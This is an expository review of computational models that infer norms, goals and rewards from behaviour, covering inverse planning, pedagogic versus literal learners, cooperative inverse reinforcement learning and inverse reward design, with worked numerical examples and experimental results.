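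In the small grammar for "red" and "circle", each extra feature divided a rule's prior by 32. By that rough measure, an exception that needs three more features would make a rule about 33,000 times less probable, and a child would need 15 relevant examples, each doubling the odds, to overcome that. A child could easily be scolded about litter 15 times, but few children see 15 cases of duress. They might learn such exceptions from stories, from adults' explanations, or by combining simpler rules they already know.

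May suggests that artificial intelligence could test Nichols's theory. If machines could not learn moral rules under the conditions in which children do, that might count against the theory.

### Machines that infer norms

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a model that learns how much weight people give to each other's welfare. Suppose a woman gives up 3 units of her own welfare so that her brother gains 10. She must value his welfare at more than 0.3 of her own. If she refuses to do the same for a stranger, she values the stranger's at less than 0.3. From choices like these, the model infers more general weights, such as one for relatives and one for people in general. It can then predict what she would do for a cousin, even if its data include none of her choices about cousins. Because these weights are abstract, a few observations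 of different people in different situations can all help to estimate them.

A learner that knows what other people value still needs a way to set its own values, so the model adds two motives. In external alignment, the learner adopts the values of people it cares about, as a child might with a parent. On its own, this would tend to average out values across a society and couldn't explain where new values come from. In internal alignment, the learner changes its weights to match its feelings about particular individuals. Someone who grows fond of one member of another group may come to value the whole group more.

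Internal alignment resembles May's explanation of changing attitudes to gay people, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also mention attitudes to same-sex marriage. Internal alignment gives the statistical theory a way to handle May's objection, but only by adding a motive that is not itself an inference about other people's rules. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explored the model through simulations, which can show that this process would produce rapid change but can't show that it caused the change in people's actual attitudes.

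Other models infer whether a norm exists from how people behave. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), people judged how likely it was that a norm against littering existed. They thought it less likely after seeing someone litter, but their estimate rose again after they saw someone else enforce the norm.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) gave simulated agents a similar task. The agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Some areas belong to particular agents, and each agent's appearance shows its role. A prohibition might bar agents from entering squares with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation might require agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30%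 polluted.

A newcomer doesn't know which of the possible norms are in force. It assumes that the other agents want apples but also follow a shared set of norms, so it learns most when they act against their own interests. Suppose an agent standing next to a neighbour's apples would take them 90% of the time if no norm forbade it, and 10% of the time if one did. Each time the newcomer sees an agent leave the apples alone, its odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 9. If it started with a probability of 1%, it would reach 45% after seeing this twice and 88% after three times. Seeing one theft would then bring it back to 45%.

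These agents can learn duties as well as prohibitions, which is relevant to the littering problem. An agent that sees cleaners remove pollution they didn't cause has evidence of a duty to keep the river clean, beyond any rule against dirtying it. Children can get similar evidence by watching whether adults pick up other people's litter, regardless of what their parents choose to comment on.

In the simulations, the agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms by trial and error from sanctions. Norms also persisted as newcomers replaced experienced agents. Groups that began with different beliefs about the norms could still settle on a shared set.

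The learning is fast partly because each agent assumes that all the others already know the norms for certain. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that this may be false, since the others may also be learning. A newcomer that avoids a neighbour's apples because it suspects a norm looks just like an agent that knows of one. A second newcomer can take the first one's caution as evidence of a norm, and the first can then take the second's caution as confirmation. This helps a group agree on a rule, but possibly one that nobody originally intended.

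## Guessing a person's goal from their actions

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated newcomers knew that the other agents wanted apples, but had to work out the rules. People more often know the rules and have to work out what somebody wants. In inverse planning, the hypotheses are goals, the data are actions, and the observer asks which goal would make the actions sensible.

Bayes' rule applies as before, but the likelihood is now the probability that a roughly rational person with that goal would act as observed. Most models calculate it with a formula that makes better actions exponentially more likely:

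P(a | s, g) = exp(−β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′)), summed over all the actions a′ open to the person

Here Q(s, a) is the lowest cost of reaching goal g from situation s if the person starts with action a. The rationality parameter, β, sets how much these costs affect the person's choice. The person acts at random when β is 0 and almost always takes the lowest-cost route when β is large.

Suppose a woman at a street corner can turn left or right. The bakery is 4 blocks away if she turns left and 6 if she turns right, and the distances to the bank are reversed. With β = 1, someone who wants the bakery is e², or 7.4, times as likely to turn left as right. If the two goals were equally probable before she turned, a left turn raises the probability of the bakery to 0.88. With β = 0.25, it rises only to 0.62, because an observer who expects people to take the longer route more often learns less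 from each turn.

The preference for narrow hypotheses also applies to goals. Suppose a shopper has five equally near shops to choose from and visits the bakery three times. If her goal is the bakery, she will go there every time. If any of the five shops would serve equally well, she will choose the bakery all three times with probability (1/5)³, or 1/125. Her visits are therefore 125 times more likely if the bakery is her goal.

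This figure depends on distance, because a visit is stronger evidence of a goal when the person has to go out of their way to make it. If the bakery is two blocks nearer than the other four shops, someone with no preference will go there 65% of the time (with β = 1), so three visits favour the narrow goal by only 3.7 to 1. If the bakery is two blocks farther than the others, three visits favour the narrow goal by about 29,000 to 1.

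### Aliens in mazes

Computer scientists had already used this idea, under the name inverse reinforcement learning, to work out a reward function from behaviour. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned it into a model of human judgment and tested it. In their opening example, a woman walking down a street suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards her goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand and set off for somewhere else.

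Their three models correspond to these explanations. One assumes a single fixed goal and treats detours as noise, one allows the goal to change, and one allows a stop along the way, called a subgoal. They also tested a rule of thumb that uses only the latest move and picks the goal that move points towards.

Participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move around a grid with a wall. In the first experiment, each time the animation paused, 16 people judged which of three marked goals the alien was heading for. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted the alien's route from a new starting point. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with people's average judgments.

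| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did well because on most paths the latest move points towards the goal. It failed where people took account of what the alien could have done instead. Some walls had a gap that gave a short cut to goal B. When the alien walked around such a wall, people thought B less likely. They still rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B when the alien's latest steps fitted both equally well.

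In the third experiment, people inferred a subgoal more readily when the detour was longer and when paths from different starting points passed through the same spot. A goal with enough subgoals can fit any path perfectly, so the model gives subgoals a lower prior, much as a grammar gives longer rules a lower prior. The model infers a subgoal only when the detour would rarely happen by chance.

These results are good evidence that people compare an action with its alternatives. They are weaker evidence about which goals people consider, because a different model performed best when the task changed. The best value of β also varied, from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third.

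### Guessing words from blocks

Observers in daily life don't usually have three marked goals to choose from. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied a game called Block Words, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word from top to bottom. It could be any English word of three to eight letters, and the blocks in each round could spell between 145 and 807 words. The 100 participants each saw 8 of the 16 rounds. Whenever the animation paused, they could type new guesses and delete old ones, and they earned more for a correct guess if their list was short.

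The model is a particle filter, like the one Piriyakulkij and colleagues used for rules. It proposes goals from partial words and keeps those that make the moves sensible. In one example, it first proposes the word "pink" and then drops it:

1. The agent puts "i" on top of "n", which already sits on "k". A simple model of English spelling suggests ways to complete "ink", including "pink".
2. The filter simulates how an agent spelling "pink" would plan its moves. It weights the word by its prior and by how well those plans explain every move so far. It also divides by the probability that the spelling model would suggest the word, so that words don't gain weight just because they come to mind easily.
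3. The agent puts "t" on top of "p". An agent spelling "pink" should have put "p" on "ink" and finished. Now it would have to take "t" off again first, so "pink" loses weight.
4. The filter draws a new set of words in proportion to their weights, and "pink" usually disappears.

As an example of the third step, suppose the agent compares plans by how many block moves they take. Finishing "pink" would have taken one move, but it takes three if the agent starts by covering "p". With β = 1, the value that fitted people best, an agent spelling "pink" is 7.4 times as likely to finish the word as to cover "p". Suppose also that these are the only two moves available, that "pink" had a probability of two thirds before the move, and that the only other candidate was a word for which the agent would be 7.4 times as likely to cover "p" as to make the other move. Covering "p" then lowers the probability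 of "pink" to 0.21. A filter that then draws two words will lose "pink" 62% of the time.

A guesser that only completed partial words would keep suggesting "pink", since "p" still goes well with "ink". An exact Bayesian learner would reject "pink", but only after considering hundreds of other words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared all three with people by measuring how much each one's guesses overlapped with people's guesses, on a scale where 1 means the two distributions are identical.

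| Compared with people's guesses | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Proposing and filtering | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact inference over all possible words | 0.31 |
| Proposing without filtering | 0.30–0.32 |
| Guesses of other people | 0.44 |

The filter resembled people most when it kept only two hypotheses. These differences are small, and the rounds designed to distinguish the models are more informative. In rounds like the "pink" example, both people and the filter were considerably more accurate than the guesser, so people seem to check whether a goal explains the moves. In rounds with a misleading start, both people and the filter with two hypotheses kept early guesses that exact inference would have given little weight.

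The researchers excluded 139 of the 800 sets of responses because the participant had added guesses without ever removing any. They reasonably took this as a failure to follow instructions. But the theory predicts that people discard guesses, so the exclusion could have made the filter appear to fit people's responses better than it does.

### Goals as programs

Many goals are more complicated than a word or a place on a map. A child might try to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) represents such a goal as a program that scores a record of what someone did. The program is a reward function, and it can specify the order in which events must happen and the conditions that must hold throughout.

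Researchers asked people to invent single-player games in a virtual child's bedroom and translated 98 of the games into programs by hand. Five of the 126 structures in these programs, including one for holding an object, made up nearly half of all occurrences, while half of the structures appeared only once. The games also reflected common sense about objects. They involved throwing balls and stacking blocks, but none involved stacking balls.

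The researchers then trained a model to tell these games from randomly damaged versions and used it to search for new games. A hundred people rated real and generated games on seven questions, mostly on a five-point scale. Generated games of the same broad kind as a real one received ratings that did not differ reliably from those of real games on any question. Generated games of a kind that no participant had invented were rated about 1.4 points less human-like.

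Agreement between raters was fairly low, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. Drawing programs from the grammar alone worked much worse, which is the result that matters most for inferring goals. A grammar that favours short programs doesn't encode that balls are for throwing, so it would be a poor prior over what people want. Davidson and colleagues suggest using their model as a prior for inferring goals from behaviour, but they did not test this. They also suspect that some goals, such as "I want to do well in school", have no obvious program.

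### Robots that work out the task

Robots usually learn by copying movements, which can take hundreds or thousands of demonstrations and still fail when someone moves the furniture. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) built a robot that instead infers the task from one to three demonstrations, then plans its own movements in a new scene.

A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, takes the demonstrations as input and proposes possible tasks as Python programs. A planning program works out ways someone could have done each task, and gives the task a higher score if the demonstrator's strategy was efficient compared with the alternatives. The vision-language model uses the scores to revise its proposals, and the robot finally adopts the program with the highest score.

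More specific tasks also score higher if they fit the demonstration. Suppose a demonstrator carries a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright. If only one in 20 efficient ways of moving the mug would keep it upright by chance, one demonstration favours "keep it upright" over "put it on the coaster" by 20 to 1, and three favour it by 8,000 to 1. The planner has to estimate this fraction by sampling movements, because it can't count all the possible movements the way a learner can count even numbers.

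The researchers tested the system on 35 simulated tasks with coloured shapes on a tabletop. In one, the learner had to put the largest triangle in the top right corner and the other triangles in the bottom left. The baseline was a vision-language model that could revise its own proposals but received no scores from the planner. The table shows how often the inferred program produced the correct result in a new scene.

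| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner's scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial, with conditions or counting | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Two more demonstrations nearly doubled success on spatial tasks when the method used the planner's scores, but hardly helped the baseline, which lacked those scores. The baseline's proposals rarely included the right task, and it had no good way to pick out the proposals that the extra demonstrations supported.

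With a real robot arm and four longer tidying and sorting tasks, the system identified the intended task 75% of the time from one demonstration. Its plans succeeded in new scenes 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, success after three demonstrations fell to 10%, and the system never identified the intended task. Four tasks are a small sample, though. The success rates are also for plans carried out in reconstructed scenes, and the physical arm dropped some objects.

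### Adding words to actions

A person's words can also be evidence of their goal. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers goals from conversation by asking a language model to play a person with each candidate goal. The likelihood for each goal is the probability that the model, in that role, would produce the user's actual words. One extra candidate is a person with no stated goal. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing" and the only listed goals are cocoa and noodles, this candidate fits best, so the system proposes more goals.

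*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that infers a person's goal from both their words and their actions. The robot helps to cook a meal after hearing vague preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast". A language model proposes recipes that fit the preferences and the cook's actions so far, then scores how relevant each possible next step is to those recipes. The robot asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs the disruption of asking, and chooses the question by expected information gain, as the Zendo player chose scenes.

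They compared methods in 967 simulated meals drawn from 30 recipes, which the robot did not know in advance. The second column shows how often during a meal the robot's best guess was right.

| Method | Best guess correct | Unnecessary steps per meal |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 45–56% | 11.4–13.1 |
| Actions alone | 50% | 11.8 |
| Dialogue alone (Ma and colleagues' method) | 57% | 13.4 |
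| Actions and language, no questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| Actions and language, with questions | 75–79% | 3.1–4.1 |

Combining actions with language barely improved the robot's best guess of the person's goal until the robot could ask questions, and it then needed about two per meal. Even without questions, the combined method made far fewer mistakes than the method based on dialogue alone. But it also planned several steps ahead, which the dialogue method did not, so better planning may explain part of the difference.

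The task was much easier when the robot had a list of the 30 recipes and many ways of cooking each one. With about one question per meal, its best guess was right 95% of the time and it took no unnecessary steps. But the simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues ran only three trials with real people, and in one the robot started blending before it had fetched all the ingredients.

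### Telling a preference from a mistake

All these methods need some assumption about how people fall short of their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot work out this assumption from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

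Suppose a man always goes to the bakery. He may like bread and act sensibly, hate bread and always do the opposite of what would serve him, or have no preferences and follow a fixed habit. With the right planner, each explanation predicts the same behaviour in every situation, so watching him for longer can't show which is correct. The formula for choosing actions has the same ambiguity. It multiplies β by the costs, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Inverse planning rules out the explanation that he hates bread only by assuming that β is positive.

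A preference for simple explanations rules out rules with needless exceptions, but it does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so the explanation that the man hates bread is about as simple as the explanation that he likes it. The explanation based on habit is close to the simplest possible, because it contains little beyond the behaviour that every explanation has to reproduce.

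A sensible account must also specify which of the man's actions were mistakes and how large those mistakes were, so it is probably longer. There is an argument for this last step but no proof, and the other results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language. But the reversed preference is enough to show that simplicity can't identify what somebody wants.

In practice, an observer can infer the wrong goal when a person keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a man wants to eat more vegetables, but the smell of the bakery draws him in on 90% of his walks to the greengrocer. An observer assumes that people choose the wrong shop at random 10% of the time. To this observer, three visits to the bakery favour "he wants cake" over "he wants vegetables" by 9³, or 729 to 1. If someone who wants cake also goes there on 90% of walks, the visits are equally likely under both goals, so each further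 visit makes the observer more confident without adding any evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People often agree about each other's motives and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. One approach is to model particular weaknesses. In work that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. That would help with the bakery if the model included temptation, but somebody has to decide which weaknesses to include.

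The later systems change the assumption without removing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that agents can plan only a limited amount at each step. Ma and colleagues call the usual formula an oversimplification, because people can be biased, short-sighted or unaware of what they want. Their system relies instead on a language model's prediction of what a person would say. The robot can get new evidence by asking questions, since the man might say that he is trying to give up cake. But it would still need to assume that his answer is a better guide to what he wants than his visits are.

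The objection limits what the accuracy figures show about recovering a real person's goal. The agents in Block Words and the simulated cooks behaved much as the models predicted. Real people also take detours for reasons that are neither preferences nor mistakes. Someone may walk around a wall because they believe the gap in it is closed, or because they want to show an onlooker the way. The objection doesn't undermine the experiments on human judgment, which measure only what people infer.

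## Learning an objective from someone who may or may not be teaching

People who know that a robot is learning from them may start teaching instead of acting as they normally would. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what a robot should assume when it can't tell which of the two a person is doing.

In their example, a robot watches a woman walk to a goal. The robot knows that pavement is always fine and has to learn whether grass is fine too. A literal person just acts well, so if grass is fine, she is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A pedagogic person acts to inform the robot, so if grass is fine, she always takes the grass. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is pedagogic.

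Suppose grass is equally likely to be fine or off limits, and the woman takes the pavement. A literal person takes the pavement half the time if grass is fine and every time if it isn't, so the literal robot gives "grass is fine" a probability of 1/3. The pedagogic robot gives it zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were fine. It learns more from the same walk, but if the woman wasn't teaching, it may be certain of something false.

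To measure the loss from this, suppose the robot can later cross a lawn, which earns 3 points if grass is fine and loses 1 if it isn't. After seeing her take the pavement, the literal robot still crosses, because its expected gain (1/3 × 3) is more than its expected loss (2/3 × 1), while the pedagogic robot stays off. Both robots cross if they saw her walk on the grass. The table shows the average points for each pairing.

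| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.5 |

A robot that wrongly assumes teaching gets 0.75 here, and one that wrongly assumes no teaching gets 1. Milli and Dragan proved that this order never reverses in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Let U(H, R) be that payoff, with H₀ and R₀ for the literal person and robot and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones. The proof has three steps:

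1. The pedagogic robot is the best reply to a pedagogic person, so U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).
2. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, so U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
3. The literal robot is the best reply to a literal person, so U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Together, the second and third steps give U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁). This holds even if the person teaches imperfectly, as long as a literal robot does at least as well when she teaches as when she acts normally.

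The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that designers should always build literal robots, because it compares two mistakes made with two different people. The better choice depends on how likely the person is to be teaching. In the lawn example, the pedagogic robot gains 0.5 points if she is teaching and loses 0.25 if she isn't, so it is the better choice whenever the chance that she is teaching is above one third.

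### Sixty people on coloured tiles

Milli and Dragan used data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), first presented in 2016. Sixty people moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. One group just earned points for their own route. The other group also knew that another person would watch their route and apply what they learned to a different grid, and that the participants would get that person's points as a bonus.

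People in the second group walked through several safe colours and often went back and forth between them. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the first group. They earned just as many points, since extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose any. People might teach less when teaching takes real effort.

Ho and colleagues also ran a standard learning algorithm on the routes. The algorithm assumes people are simply doing the task, but it recovered the reward function better when they were trying to teach. This agrees with the second step of the proof, in which teaching helps even a robot whose algorithm doesn't account for it.

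Milli and Dragan then tested how often each robot's best guess among the eight reward functions was right. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one even when people were trying to teach. That difference was not significant, so the result is better read as showing no benefit from assuming that people are teaching than as showing harm.

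The result is still surprising, because the pedagogic robot used a leading psychological model of teaching, with settings chosen to match these same demonstrations. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. Real teachers must therefore have differed from the model in ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more than the literal one.

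One difference is that people vary in how they teach. The pedagogic model better described only 70% of the people asked to teach, and the literal model better described the rest. In a simulated population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Milli and Dragan point out that 90% would still have been better than the literal robot, so variation between literal and pedagogic behaviour can't be the whole explanation. They don't know what the other differences were.

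### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, one in which they mix literal and pedagogic actions. This model predicted the teachers' routes far better, but the robot's estimates of the reward function did not improve.

They explain how this can happen with a small numerical example, which is easier to follow with a cook who wants either soup or salad. She purées tomatoes only for soup, chops spinach only for salad, and may slice bread for either. Over nine meals, a robot sees one action per meal:

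| Dish | Purées tomatoes | Slices bread | Chops spinach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup (3 meals) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Salad (6 meals) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The first model has these proportions exactly right. The second has them right for soup, but in it a cook making salad slices bread two thirds of the time and chops spinach one third of the time. The nine actions are four times as probable under the first model, but the second gives the correct set of dishes a higher probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125. This is because only sliced bread leaves any doubt about the dish. If the robot considers both dishes equally likely beforehand, then when it sees bread, the first model gives salad a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 2/3. Salad was the right answer in two of the three bread meals.

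The example proves the point, but only because the robot's prior is wrong. Salad was twice as common as soup, which the robot didn't expect, and the second model's mistake about bread happens to compensate for this. With a prior of 2/3 for salad, the first model gives the correct dishes a probability of 0.148 and the second gives them 0.128. A better model of behaviour can therefore make inference worse when another of the robot's assumptions is wrong, as is probably usual.

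Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They first show that a tiny error in the model of a person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward, but only by inventing a person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions the robot has seen. They then prove a limit on the average error under more natural conditions:

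average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person

The divergence is the measure of change that the Zendo player used to choose scenes, applied here to the probabilities of actions. The number c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The main condition rules out people who turn away from one option as another becomes more valuable, then return to the first as the other's value keeps rising.

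Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. As the model of the players became more accurate, the error in the inferred reward fell. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan, because a better model can lower the upper limit on the error without reducing the error itself. Hong and colleagues also combined the ten people into one average player, which removed the differences between people that caused some of the pedagogic robot's errors.

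Other wrong assumptions about a person can do more damage than a wrong guess about whether they are teaching. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated people who were still learning a task while a robot watched. The robot initially gave each of 25 possible reward functions a probability of 4%. When it assumed the people were already skilled, it gave the true one barely more than that after 181 demonstrations. It usually did much better when it modeled them as learners, even if the model was somewhat wrong about how they learned.

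### Why a robot might assume teaching anyway

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the argument for expecting people to teach. It describes a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. The robot tries to get the person what she wants, so if it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to fetch coffee for her rather than for itself.

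In the main example, a woman makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), whereas someone thinking only of her own turn would do so only at exactly 0.5.

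Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, a standard algorithm also learned more from teaching than from expert performance. But the robot doesn't have to assume it is being taught for teaching to help. In the paperclip example, a literal robot and a pedagogic robot would respond the same way to each of the woman's choices, so she gets the full benefit of teaching with either.

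*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a kitchen task in which it does matter whether the robot assumes the person is teaching. A woman wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. She then waits instead of adding spinach. A pedagogic robot infers that if she wanted salad, she would have added the spinach to make her goal clear, so it switches to soup. A literal robot continues making salad after the same wait.

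In simulations with four possible recipes and fairly rational cooks, the cook and robot made the right dish 97% of the time when the cook taught and the robot expected teaching, but only 46% of the time when the cook acted as if alone and the robot took the cook's actions literally. When the cooks' choices were much noisier, the figures fell to 29% and 24%. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a faster way to solve such games and saw the same pattern in larger games.

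These comparisons are between two well-matched pairs, so they show how much a pair can gain when both sides know the convention. They don't cover the case that worried Milli and Dragan, where a robot expects teaching and the person isn't teaching.

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) later simulated that case, giving artificial learners 100 demonstrations of each goal from a teacher that made no effort to be informative. Learners designed for teaching, called "pragmatic" learners, scored 0.52 on a combined measure of inferring and reaching goals, compared with 0.15 for literal learners. This result need not contradict the proof, which assumes that the literal robot is the best possible reply to a literal person. A learner trained on limited data may be far from that. The pragmatic learners also had extra training in predicting their own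 goals.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply more directly to Milli and Dragan in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, arguing that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. Suppose a person and a robot are building with blocks, starting from a stack of two. Structure A needs the next block at the side, while structure B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A literal person who wants A always puts the next block at the side, and one who wants B does so half the time, so a side block favours A by only 2 to 1.

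If the robot initially gives A a probability of 25%, a side block raises it to only 40%. The robot then puts a block on top and completes B. The person could not have prevented this, because a block on top would have been stronger evidence for B. It also doesn't help if the robot thinks she is perfectly rational.

A pedagogic robot expects someone who wants B to put the block on top, because only that move identifies B. It therefore takes a block placed at the side to mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this gives people more control over the robot even if its model of them is inaccurate. That is true for a user who knows how the robot will interpret her moves, but someone who wants B and starts with the side block without intending it as a signal could end up with A. The argument supports telling users which moves the robot will treat as signals more than it supports assuming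 that they already know.

### Asking, or assuming less

Most of the work that started this debate dates from 2016 to 2019. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to make the robot rely less on guessing whether a person is teaching.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, let the robot ask questions. In their example, someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to show that she does. In their model, the probability of a demonstration depends on how much she cares about each feature multiplied by how much attention she gave it. If either number is near zero, so is the product, and the robot can't tell which one it was from more demonstrations of the same sort.

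The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and uses a language model to judge which could matter for the task. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, for example the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take this into account. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues recovered the reward function significantly better this way than with random questions or additional ordinary demonstrations. The robot no longer has to guess whether the person is teaching, because it has asked her to teach it about a specific feature.

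Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, avoid the question in another way. A maths problem may have millions of correct written solutions, and a teacher may choose among them in any way. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the rule for what counts as correct comes from a limited set of candidates. They prove that a learner can then answer nearly as well as the teacher, using a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The usual method, choosing the model of the teacher that makes the examples most probable, can fail in this setting.

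The guarantee covers new questions of the same kind as the old ones. A robot that only has to repeat the woman's walk can stay on the pavement without learning whether grass is fine, but if the pavement were closed, it would need to know that.

A person and a robot could also work out a convention as they go. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms for both partners in a repeated game. In the long run, they earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, but this guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief about computation is false.

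### A written objective as evidence

Engineers often write down a reward function instead of demonstrating a task. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should treat the written function, too, as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works when she tests it on maps with dirt and grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which she never thought about. If the robot takes the reward function literally, it may drive into the lava.

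In inverse reward design, the robot assumes that Alice chose her reward function because it led to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. Let w be the weights she really gives to each kind of terrain, w̃ the weights she wrote down, and M the training map. Then

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists how many steps the robot takes on each kind of terrain, on average, when it follows w̃ on the training map. The product w · φ̃ is how good that behaviour is by Alice's true standards, and β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule gives

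P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function Alice could have written. Dividing by it stops the robot from favouring weights that would make any behaviour look good.

The training map has no lava, so the number of steps on lava is zero whichever reward function Alice writes. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's beliefs about grass become more definite, but its beliefs about lava stay the same, whatever lava weight Alice wrote.

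Whether uncertainty makes the robot cautious depends on how it plans and on its prior. Suppose it thinks that crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and that going around is worth −2. The average value of crossing is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, so it goes around, accepting −2 to avoid a possible −10. A robot that maximizes expected reward would also go around if its prior allowed for disasters. For example, if the possible values were −100, 0 and +10, again equally likely, the average value of crossing would be −30.

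In simulations, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. They still did so when they had no lava detector and had to work from 50 sensor readings. All the robots did worse when Alice's reward depended on a program that classified terrain. The program sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. The robots that used inverse reward design had a harder inference to make because they had to work from the program's classifications. Inverse reward design also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree. The robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so it went to a target that both recognized.

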